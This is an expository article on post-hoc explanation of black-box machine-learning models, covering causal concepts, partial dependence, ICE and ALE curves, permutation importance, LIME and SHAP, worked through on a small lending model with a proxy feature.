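# Explaining black-box models: controlled explanations, unfair treatment and causal structure

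## Opaque models and explanations made after training

Post-hoc explanation means explaining a machine-learning model's outputs after training, without changing the model. It is needed because employers, courts, hospitals and lenders rely on models that most people affected by them cannot read, since the formula is either secret or contains millions of numbers. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) lists four reasons for wanting an explanation: to justify a particular decision, to find faults in a system, to improve its accuracy, and to learn from the patterns that training has extracted from data. The last is the most demanding, because it uses the model as evidence about the world.

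### From data to a prediction

Most of the models in question come out of supervised learning, which starts from a table of past cases. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant. Each column but one is a feature, an input variable such as income. The remaining column holds the target, the real-world quantity that the modeller wants to predict, for instance whether the applicant repaid. Training is a search through a large family of functions for the one whose outputs lie closest to the recorded targets. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, write the search as

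f = argmin over h in H of Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ holds the features of case i, yᵢ is its target, and H is the family of functions, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a given shape. The loss ℓ measures how bad the output h(xᵢ) is when the true value is yᵢ. The selected function f is the trained model. Given a new applicant's features, it returns a prediction, which Molnar's *Terminology* describes as the model's guess at the target.

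The target, usually written Y, and the prediction, usually written Ŷ, are separate variables. For yes-or-no decisions, the model normally produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) note in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that when training uses cross-entropy, a standard loss for such targets, the best possible score is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of positive outcomes among cases with features x. That quantity is the same whether a feature causes the outcome or is only associated with it, so training does not favor causes over other predictive features.

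### What makes a model a black box

A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to understand. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, mention deliberate concealment, the reader's lack of technical training, and the model's size or complexity as sources of opacity. Disclosure removes concealment but does little about size. A doctor given every parameter of a diagnostic network would see millions of weights and learn nothing more about the patient from them.

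Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish inference opacity from training opacity. With inference opacity, experts cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. With training opacity, they cannot explain how the data led to the model's particular parameters, since tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the final model. Most post-hoc methods address inference opacity.

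A model can also be opaque because access to it is limited. In the setting that Loftus and colleagues study, the person explaining the model can submit inputs and record outputs but cannot look inside, so a one-line formula is as opaque as an enormous network. Loftus and colleagues point out that every explanation built from queries depends on the synthetic inputs submitted as well as on the model f. Two analysts can therefore query the same model honestly and reach different explanations because they chose different inputs.

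### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid the problem is to train a model that people can read from the start, such as a linear regression with few terms or a short decision tree. This is called intrinsic, or built-in, interpretability. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes review papers for repeatedly confusing it with the explanation of black boxes. Whether readable models should replace black boxes altogether is a separate dispute.

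Some post-hoc methods are model-specific, meaning that they use the model's internals. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and computing them requires a neural network or another model with gradients. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* summarizes model-agnostic methods in four steps: sample some data, change values in it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate them. In permutation importance, a simple example, the analyst shuffles one column, so that each row has another row's value for that feature, and measures how much the model's error grows. The lender can later replace the model and keep using the same routine.

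Explanation methods can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction. LIME, for instance, fits a simple, readable surrogate model to the original model's behaviour around a single case, and a counterfactual explanation presents a slightly altered case that would have received a different decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

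These distinctions are independent in principle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats stage, type and scope as three separate axes, yet finds that most methods in its field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) also finds mostly post-hoc techniques for language models, with an emphasis on local ones because individual predictions are easier to inspect. According to *GFGE* (2026), the same few axes still organise the literature, although hybrid methods can have several labels.

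The distinction between opaque and readable models is somewhat blurry. Ensembles of boosted trees are considered opaque, but an ensemble whose trees each have a single split is just a sum of one-feature curves that anyone can plot. Logistic regression is considered readable, even though turning its coefficients into effects on a probability takes extra computation after training.

### A small lending model

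A model simple enough to check by hand makes it possible to say when an explanation is right. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

f = I + 2Z

and approves anyone who scores 4 or more. I is income, on a scale where the mean is 3. Z is a neighbourhood flag, 1 for areas the lender favours and 0 for the rest. Applicants belong to one of two equally large groups, A = 0 and A = 1, which might stand for race. Group membership influences where people live: Z = 1 for 80% of group 0 and for 20% of group 1. Income is independent of everything else.

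A is not an input to the model. Even so, the mean score is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 in group 0 and 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4 in group 1, on either side of the approval line. The whole gap comes through Z, which acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a characteristic the model does not receive. (Whether the gap is unfair depends on a definition of fairness, which the arithmetic cannot supply.)

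One applicant is enough to illustrate the local questions. The applicant has A = 1, I = 2.5 and Z = 0, and scores 2.5, which is 1.5 short of approval.

### Causal vocabulary

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct causal link as an arrow from cause (the parent) to effect (the child). No path along the arrows leads back to its start. For the lending model, the graph is A → Z → score ← I. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, stresses that leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim. Here, leaving out an arrow from A to I assumes that group membership does not affect income.

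Z is a mediator in this graph, a variable that transmits the influence of one variable to another. Among applicants with the same Z, the influence of A on the score disappears because both groups average 3 + 2Z.

The score is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Selecting cases by a collider, or by something that depends on it, can create associations between variables that are otherwise unrelated. Income and neighbourhood are unrelated among all applicants, but an approved applicant with Z = 0 must have an income of at least 4, while one with Z = 1 needs only 2. Someone who studied only approved loans would wrongly conclude that people in favoured neighbourhoods tend to earn less.

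A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Carloni gives the example of ice-cream sales and shark attacks, both of which rise in summer. In the lending model, group can confound neighbourhood and repayment once repayment is added to the graph. If, for example, 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 repay regardless of neighbourhood, then 86% of applicants with Z = 1 repay, because 80% of them are in group 0. Only 74% of applicants with Z = 0 repay, because 80% of them are in group 1. Neighbourhood therefore predicts a difference of 12 percentage points in repayment without causing it.

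A structural causal model turns the graph into equations. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, defines it as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of variables to account for, and one equation for each of the latter that gives its value from its parents and its background variable. For the lending example the equations could be:

- A = U₁, where U₁ is 0 or 1 with equal chance
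- Z = 1 if U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.6A, and 0 otherwise, where U₂ is a uniform draw between 0 and 1
- I = U₃, where U₃ is a draw with mean 3
- score = I + 2Z

The U's are independent of one another. An intervention, written do(Z = 1), replaces the equation for Z with Z = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged.

Setting a value is different from seeing it. An analyst who sees Z = 1 in a file can infer that the applicant belongs to group 0 with probability 0.8. If the city somehow moved everyone into favoured neighbourhoods, half of the people there would still belong to each group. Under the repayment rates above, do(Z = 1) and do(Z = 0) therefore both give a repayment rate of 80%, the plain average of 90% and 70%. The general recipe is back-door adjustment:

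P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c)

where c runs over the values of the confounder. It works only if somebody has measured enough variables to cut off every confounding path, and an unmeasured common cause leaves no obvious trace in the data.

### Three questions about one feature

"Does neighbourhood matter?" is at least three questions.

An explanation may be only about the model, describing what f does with a given input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by separating a person's true features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. An analyst can change the numbers without changing the person. Changing Z from 0 to 1 in this way adds 2 to the score, while changing A adds nothing because A is not an input.

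It may instead be about how predictions would change if the feature changed in the world and the other inputs changed as a result. A then matters, because replacing do(A = 1) with do(A = 0) raises the share of people with Z = 1 from 20% to 80%, and so the average score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Querying f cannot reveal that number, because it depends on A's effect on Z. For Z and I the answer is the same as before, since neither causes another input.

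It may instead be about the real outcome. König and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether hospital visitors without a recent test have Covid, using their symptoms among other things. Cough drops would change the symptoms and therefore the prediction, but not the infection. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains more generally that predictive models use any helpful association with the target, whatever its causal direction. A variable can therefore be a cause of the prediction without being a cause of the target.

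| Change | Effect on the score, input overwritten | Average effect on the score, change made in the world | Effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income I up by 1 | +1 | +1 | not fixed by f |
| Neighbourhood Z from 0 to 1 | +2 | +2 | not fixed by f |
| Group A from 1 to 0 | 0 | +1.2 | not fixed by f |

The last column is the one people most often try to fill in from the first. A simulation by Loftus and colleagues shows that this can fail even with a flexible model and no hidden confounder. They generated parental income P, school funding F = 2P³ plus noise, and graduates' starting salary S = F − P² plus noise. With funding held fixed, higher parental income lowers the salary. But a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) trained on these data predicted higher salaries as P rose with F fixed, probably because P and F rise together and the data contain few cases that separate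 their effects. The reading described the model correctly but gave the wrong sign for the effect of parental income on salary at fixed funding.

By default, explanation methods describe the model, not the world, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). A description of the model is often what the user needs. In genetics, where an explanation can likewise be about either the model or the biological system, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) recommends model-level explanations for auditing and validation, and system-level ones for discovery and planning. Model-level explanations are also generally easier to compute, because the analyst can vary features one at a time without working out what else would change.

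Karimi takes a stricter view, that all questions about explanation are causal and that complete answers require the true causal model. This requirement is easy to meet when the question is about the model alone. The trained function is then the causal system, anyone with query access can experiment on it, and Janzing and colleagues need to know only that inputs cause outputs. To predict how scores respond to a change in the world, an analyst also needs the causal relations among the features. Predicting how repayment responds requires knowing its place in the causal graph, which querying the lender's formula will not reveal.

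## Curves of how predictions respond to one input

Overwriting one input of the lending model changes the score by the same amount for every applicant. In most models the change also depends on the other inputs in the row, so the analyst has to look at many rows and decide how to combine the results.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot in 2001. If rᵢ stands for all the other features of row i, the average prediction with the feature set to x, estimated from N rows, is

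PD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, rᵢ)

The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of K values for the feature, such as its percentiles.
2. Write the first grid value into that feature's column in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Query the model on the altered rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and join the averages with a line.

For the lending model, the partial dependence on Z is 3 at Z = 0 and 5 at Z = 1. The partial dependence on income x is x + 1, because 2Z averages 1. The curve for group membership A is flat at 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, because A is not an input, although the groups' actual mean scores are 4.6 and 3.4. The flat curve correctly shows that the formula does not use A, but it is not evidence that the two groups fare equally well.

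In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) draw one curve per row, f(x, rᵢ) against x, instead of averaging over the rows. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The partial dependence curve is their average.

The average can hide a feature's effect. Take f = x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, whatever the value of x₁. Each row gives a line whose slope is its value of x₂. At any x₁ the average is (x₁ − x₁)/2 = 0, so the partial dependence curve is flat even though x₁ affects the prediction in every row. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

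Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a clinical trial of 156 depressed patients given either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The fitted model's partial dependence on treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the predicted score on a standard depression scale by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted better outcomes with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

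An interaction in the model could still be an accident of fitting. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 sets of outcomes with no interaction between treatment and the other features, refitted the model to each set, and mixed the real plot in with the 19 resulting plots. The real plot was easy to pick out, and a viewer guessing at random would choose it only one time in twenty.

### Combinations that never occur

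Both kinds of curve rely on altered rows, some of which may be absurd. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of long job tenure combined with young age. A model will return a prediction for a 20-year-old with thirty years of service, but it is extrapolating beyond its training data, so no training case constrains that prediction.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curve of a regression tree with 100 leaves was much too high at small values of x₁. A tree predicts one value throughout each leaf, and no training cases combined a small x₁ with a large x₂, so the leaves that cover this region can take their values from cases in which both were large. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, for example, the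 true value is 1.01, but a leaf whose training cases lie near (0.9, 0.9) gives about 1.71.

A model can fit its training data well and still predict badly in regions where it had no data. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, trained two random forests on data whose features had a correlation of −0.9. Each forest explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. On a grid that included the corners with no training data, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form.

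ICE curves offer a partial check, because the analyst can put a dot on each curve at the case's actual input value. Goldstein and colleagues trained a neural network on ratings of white wines, and its curves for many low-alcohol wines turned upwards at high pH, where there were no dots.

What Apley calls a marginal plot, or M plot, avoids extrapolation by averaging predictions at each x over only the rows whose own value is near x. Apley rejects it because the effect it shows for one feature includes the effects of any features that vary with it. In the simulated data, the M plot for x₁ is close to x₁ + x₁², although the true effect is just x₁. In the lending example, the M plot for A gives the two group means, so the effect it shows for A includes the effect of Z.

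### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy, the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, also uses only nearby rows, but averages *differences* between predictions:

1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals that hold about equally many rows.
2. For each row, query the model twice, with the feature at the upper edge of the row's own interval and then at the lower edge. Keep the other features as they are, and subtract.
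3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant c so that the curve has mean zero over the data.

With edges z₀ to z_K and nₖ rows in interval k, this is

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

where k runs up to the interval containing x and i runs over the rows in interval k. The subtraction removes the correlated feature. For f = x₁ + x₂², each difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, and the sum recovers the straight line. On Apley's simulated data the ALE curves were close to the truth, and they stayed close in all 50 repetitions of a similar experiment with neural networks. Many of the partial dependence curves from those networks were too inaccurate to be of use.

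ALE also needs fewer model queries than partial dependence, 2N instead of K × N, where N is the number of records and K is the number of grid values. On census records of 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical, so real data do not always cause the problem that ALE is meant to solve.

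In exchange, the analyst loses the level of the prediction, because an ALE curve shows only how the prediction changes. Categories need an order, because the curve adds up changes from one category to the next. Wide intervals bring back some extrapolation, while narrow ones contain few rows. An ALE curve is also still an average, so in the example where x₂ is +1 or −1 equally often, it is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

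The most serious objection concerns features that are correlated and also interact. Suppose again that f = x₁ × x₂, but now with both features standard normal with correlation ρ. Partial dependence for x₁ is zero everywhere. For ALE, the local slope at x₁ is the average x₂ among cases with that x₁, which is ρx₁, and accumulating it gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley's 2016 text omits the factor of one half.) The ALE curve for the same formula therefore changes with the correlation in the population.

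Grömping considers this the same kind of conceptual flaw that disqualifies M plots. Her example is the model 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. The partial dependence slope for x₂ is 0.5 whatever the correlation between x₁ and x₂. With a correlation of 0.9, the ALE slope rises from 0.14 at x₂ = 40 to 0.86 at x₂ = 60, and with −0.9 it falls from 0.86 to 0.14. Apley defends the ALE curve on the grounds that it reflects the slopes at cases that exist, and argues that nobody should interpret a one-feature curve alone when interactions are strong.

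The ALE values correctly describe how the model responds around typical cases, but a reader would be wrong to take the bend as a property of the formula in x₂ alone. Grömping proposes splitting the rows into bands of the correlated feature and drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each band, only over the range that occurs in it. This shows the interaction and avoids most of the feature combinations that don't occur in the data.

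### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. If x̃ᵢ is the value that row i receives in the shuffle, the importance is

(1/N) Σᵢ [ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ, rᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ, rᵢ), yᵢ)]

Suppose the true outcome in the lending example equals the score, so the model makes no errors before shuffling, and let ℓ be squared error. Shuffling Z changes its value in half the rows, and each change moves the score by 2, so the importance of Z is 0.5 × 2² = 2. The importance of A is 0.

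Shuffling creates impossible rows, just as a grid does. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men. They simulated an outcome from ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1, and gave two of those five a correlation of 0.9. When they measured importance by shuffling in random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The order was correct for linear regression.

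Linear models lose this protection once they contain interactions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices. The top feature, the share of land zoned for large lots, had an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices (84). When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, its importance fell to 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, so one cannot tell from the type of model alone whether extrapolation will matter.

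In the restricted version, conditional permutation, the analyst draws the new value from cases that resemble the row in its other features. Hooker and Mentch show that this gives much the same ranking as dropping the feature, retraining the model and measuring the lost accuracy. Both methods split importance between two correlated features, because each can substitute for the other.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, think this is as bad as extrapolation. In a linear model with standard normal features, a feature with coefficient β and correlation ρ to one other feature has conditional importance β²(1 − ρ²), up to a constant factor. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that is 0.19. An uncorrelated feature with a coefficient of only 0.5 has importance 0.25 and ranks higher, although a unit change in it changes the prediction by half as much.

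The disagreement comes from asking different questions. The value 0.19 is sensible for deciding whether to stop collecting a feature, which depends on what it adds to the others, but too low for auditing how strongly the formula's output responds to the input. To measure that response, Zhu and Apley accumulate local differences along paths through the data, without averaging them first, and take the variance of the resulting curves. Features absent from the model get a score of zero. In their experiments, the rankings agreed closely with those from ordinary permutation when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it did not.

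### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what happens to the other features while one of them varies.

| Method | What the analyst does | Other features | Result for A | Result for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | writes one value into every row | keep the values of all rows | flat at 4 | from 3 to 5 |
| ICE | varies the feature in one row | keep that row's values | flat | +2 in each row |
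| M plot | selects rows, changes nothing | vary along with the feature | 4.6 and 3.4 | from 3 to 5 |
| ALE | moves the feature across a short interval | keep the values of rows in that interval | flat | +2 |
| Permutation importance | shuffles the column | keep the values of all rows | 0 | 2 |
| Permutation within groups | shuffles among rows with the same A | keep the values of all rows | 0 | 1.28 |

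The last row is a case of relative feature importance, in which the analyst chooses which features to condition on when shuffling. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package, treats ordinary and conditional permutation as the two extremes of this method. Within either group, two randomly drawn applicants differ in Z with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which gives an importance of 0.32 × 4 = 1.28. The difference between 2 and 1.28 is the part of Z's importance associated with group membership.

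*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) follows the usual advice, recommending partial dependence and ICE for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) also offers ALE as the alternative when inputs are correlated. Given Grömping's objection, it makes sense to look at ICE curves as well and, if they are not parallel, at separate curves for each band. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether extrapolation has inflated importance scores, with conditional permutation as the fallback.

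The advice on which data to use has changed more. Analysts have long disagreed about whether to compute these curves on the training data or on cases held back from training. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) compared both in simulations and found that the bias from reusing training data was negligible, while the smaller size of the held-back set made the estimates substantially worse, especially for ALE. For one feature of an overfitted boosted-tree model with 1,250 cases, the variance of the ALE curve was 1.02 on the training data and 4.66 on the held-back fifth, where 250 rows were spread over about 100 intervals. Averaging curves over five cross-validation splits reduced the variance to 0.66. The finding does not extend to permutation importance, which depends on the model's errors, because an overfitted model makes unusually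 small errors on its training data.

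## Dividing one prediction among its inputs

Curves and importance scores describe a model over many cases, but a rejected applicant wants to know what counted in one decision. Attribution methods assign each feature a number for that decision. The applicant from the lending example has A = 1, I = 2.5 and Z = 0 and scores 2.5. The average score is 4, so the difference to divide among the features is −1.5.

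The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, switch features off in many combinations, query the model each time and fit a simple formula to the outputs. Most models cannot run with a blank input, so a switched-off feature still needs some value, and the choice of that value alone can change the explanation.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. LIME starts by redescribing the case in terms a person can read. For a text, these are the presence or absence of each word, even if the model itself works with long vectors of numbers. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels. The method then has four steps:

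1. Switch off a random selection of the words or patches, and do this N times.
2. Query the model on each altered case z.
3. Weight each altered case by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width.
4. Pick K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit their weights by least squares.

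The surrogate g that comes out is an approximate solution to

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the on/off description of z, and G is the family of readable models. The loss L is large when g imitates f badly near x. The penalty Ω measures complexity, and in the linear version it is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that. Step 4 approximates the best set of K features with the lasso because finding it exactly would take too long.

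Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Measuring accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection did not reveal this reliance on irrelevant words.

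The kernel width determines which samples count as near, and changing it can reverse the sign of an explanation. Suppose f(x) = x³ − 3x and the case to explain is x = 0, where the curve has slope −3. If the weighted samples follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation s, the best-fitting line has slope 3s² − 3, which is −2.25 for s = 0.5 and +9 for s = 2. The narrow fit describes the curve near x = 0 and the wide fit describes its general rise, but the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

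*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that such sign changes can happen in the standard version for tables. It recommends large widths, because all the coefficients vanish at very small ones. But a large enough width gives every sample nearly the same weight, so the explanation is hardly local. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), shrinking the width in the on/off version turns LIME into leave-one-out, which records how the output changes when one feature at a time is missing. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a wider kernel makes repeated runs agree more closely but fits the model worse around the case.

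Random sampling also adds variation to LIME's explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists fidelity and stability among the problems that LIME's many variants try to solve. The readable description of the input can also be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled cases and showing the user the result with the explanation.

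None of this matters for the lending model. If the analyst replaces switched-off inputs with their averages, the output starts at 4 and falls by 0.5 when the applicant's income is switched on and by 1 when the neighbourhood is switched on. This formula is linear, so LIME recovers the coefficients −0.5 and −1 at any width.

### The Shapley value

LIME's weights need not add up to anything in particular. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation, always adds up. A game consists of M players and a function v(S) that gives the worth of every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. Player j receives

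φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all coalitions without j. An equivalent recipe is to let the players enter a room one at a time, note how much each one adds on entering, and average over all M! possible orders. With three players, a given player enters first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and in the remaining third finds exactly one of the other two already there.

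In the application to models, the players are the features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for R and Python, credits the idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the four properties that single out this division:

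- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

No other rule has all four properties. Because of efficiency, Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average over everyone, whereas LIME's weights refer to an average over similar cases, as Aas and colleagues point out.

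### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected the two methods. They noticed that LIME and several other techniques all produce a formula of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼ z′ⱼ

with z′ⱼ equal to 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is absent. Among such formulas, they proved, only the one with Shapley values satisfies three conditions. It matches the model's output for the case, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. They named the method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

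They also proved that LIME's own regression returns Shapley values if the analyst drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance kernel with

k(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight 0.0014. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show what a feature does almost alone and what it adds when almost everything else is known. LIME, by contrast, favours only coalitions close to the complete case. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to be exact for both.

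Kernel SHAP, the practical version, works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions, with probabilities that follow the kernel.
2. For each coalition, keep the case's own values for the features in it, and copy the other values from each of a number of background rows.
3. Query the model on these mixed rows and average the outputs to get v(S).
4. Fit the linear formula by least squares, requiring φ₀ to equal the average prediction and the shares to add up to the difference from it.

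A sample of 1,000 coalitions with 100 background rows takes 100,000 queries. Exact values need all 2ᴹ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that even with independent features, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected output. When the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

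Sampling methods have improved since 2017. *PolySHAP* (2026) uses a sampling scheme that has an error guarantee and, for ordinary Kernel SHAP, amounts to drawing every coalition size equally often. It also fits polynomials instead of linear functions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that, with the right weights, a polynomial fitted to all the coalitions still yields the exact Shapley values. When only a sample is available, a polynomial can fit the game more closely than a linear function.

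Decision trees allow a much better shortcut because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so an algorithm can process whole groups of coalitions at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the running time of the original TreeSHAP algorithm as proportional to TLD², for T trees with L leaves and depth D. Later versions are faster. In the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmarks, on five text datasets with tree ensembles up to 100 levels deep, TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per case, and a successor, Linear TreeSHAP, took between 7 and 87. Analysts can also train trees to imitate another black box and explain the trees instead, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) mentions, although the values then describe the imitation.

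### What to put in place of an absent feature

Everything so far has left v(S) partly open. There are two main ways of defining it:

- Marginal filling draws the absent features from the whole population, whatever the known features are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional filling draws them only from cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Many papers call these interventional and observational SHAP. If the features in S are independent of the rest, the two agree.

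Suppose now that the lender's software passes group membership A to the model as a third input, which the formula I + 2Z ignores. Income is independent of the other features, so it subtracts 0.5 whenever it becomes known. The difference is in A and Z:

| What is known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 |
| A = 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Z = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A = 1 and Z = 0 | 3 | 3 |

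Under marginal filling, learning A never changes anything, and learning Z always subtracts 1. Under conditional filling, learning A first lowers the expected score by 0.6, because only 20% of group 1 live in favoured areas. Learning Z afterwards lowers it by another 0.4. If Z comes first it takes the full 1.0, and A adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the final values:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
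|---|---|---|
| Income I | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neighbourhood Z | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Group A | 0 | −0.3 |
| Sum | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Both columns are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms apply to a given game v, and each column uses a different v. The uniqueness theorem therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

The conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. If A is not among the players, Z gets −1.0 under both definitions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw this dependence in health survey records of 25,535 people in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features that did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a conditional share and the other features' shares shrank, while its marginal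 share was zero.

Even marginal values depend on the background population. The applicant's neighbourhood counts for −1.6 when the background is group 0 alone, whose mean score is 4.6, and for −0.4 when it is group 1, whose mean is 3.4. A statement of how many points someone lost because of their address is therefore incomplete without the comparison group.

### True to the model or true to the data

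Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but computed it with marginal filling, treating features as independent to make the calculation feasible. Other researchers have since argued over whether the definition or the computation needed correcting.

Janzing and colleagues defend the computation. Overwriting some of a program's inputs does not change the others, so the average output after such an intervention is exactly the marginal v(S). Their counterexample to conditional filling is the model f = x₁ with a second input that the model ignores but that always equals the first. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal chance. When x₁ = 1, conditional filling gives the ignored input 0.25, half of the total. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that a fairness auditor may conclude from a non-zero share that a model uses a forbidden feature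 when it does not. In the lending example, the −0.3 for A could lead an auditor to make this mistake.

Defenders of conditional filling argue that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction from the known features. Aas and colleagues point out that the conditional average minimises the expected squared error of this guess. If we know only that the applicant belongs to group 1, the best guess at the score is 3.4, and a method that still gives 4 discards information. Defenders also object that marginal filling, like partial dependence and permutation importance, queries the model on combinations that never occur. According to *shapr*, the model's outputs for such combinations have little practical relevance.

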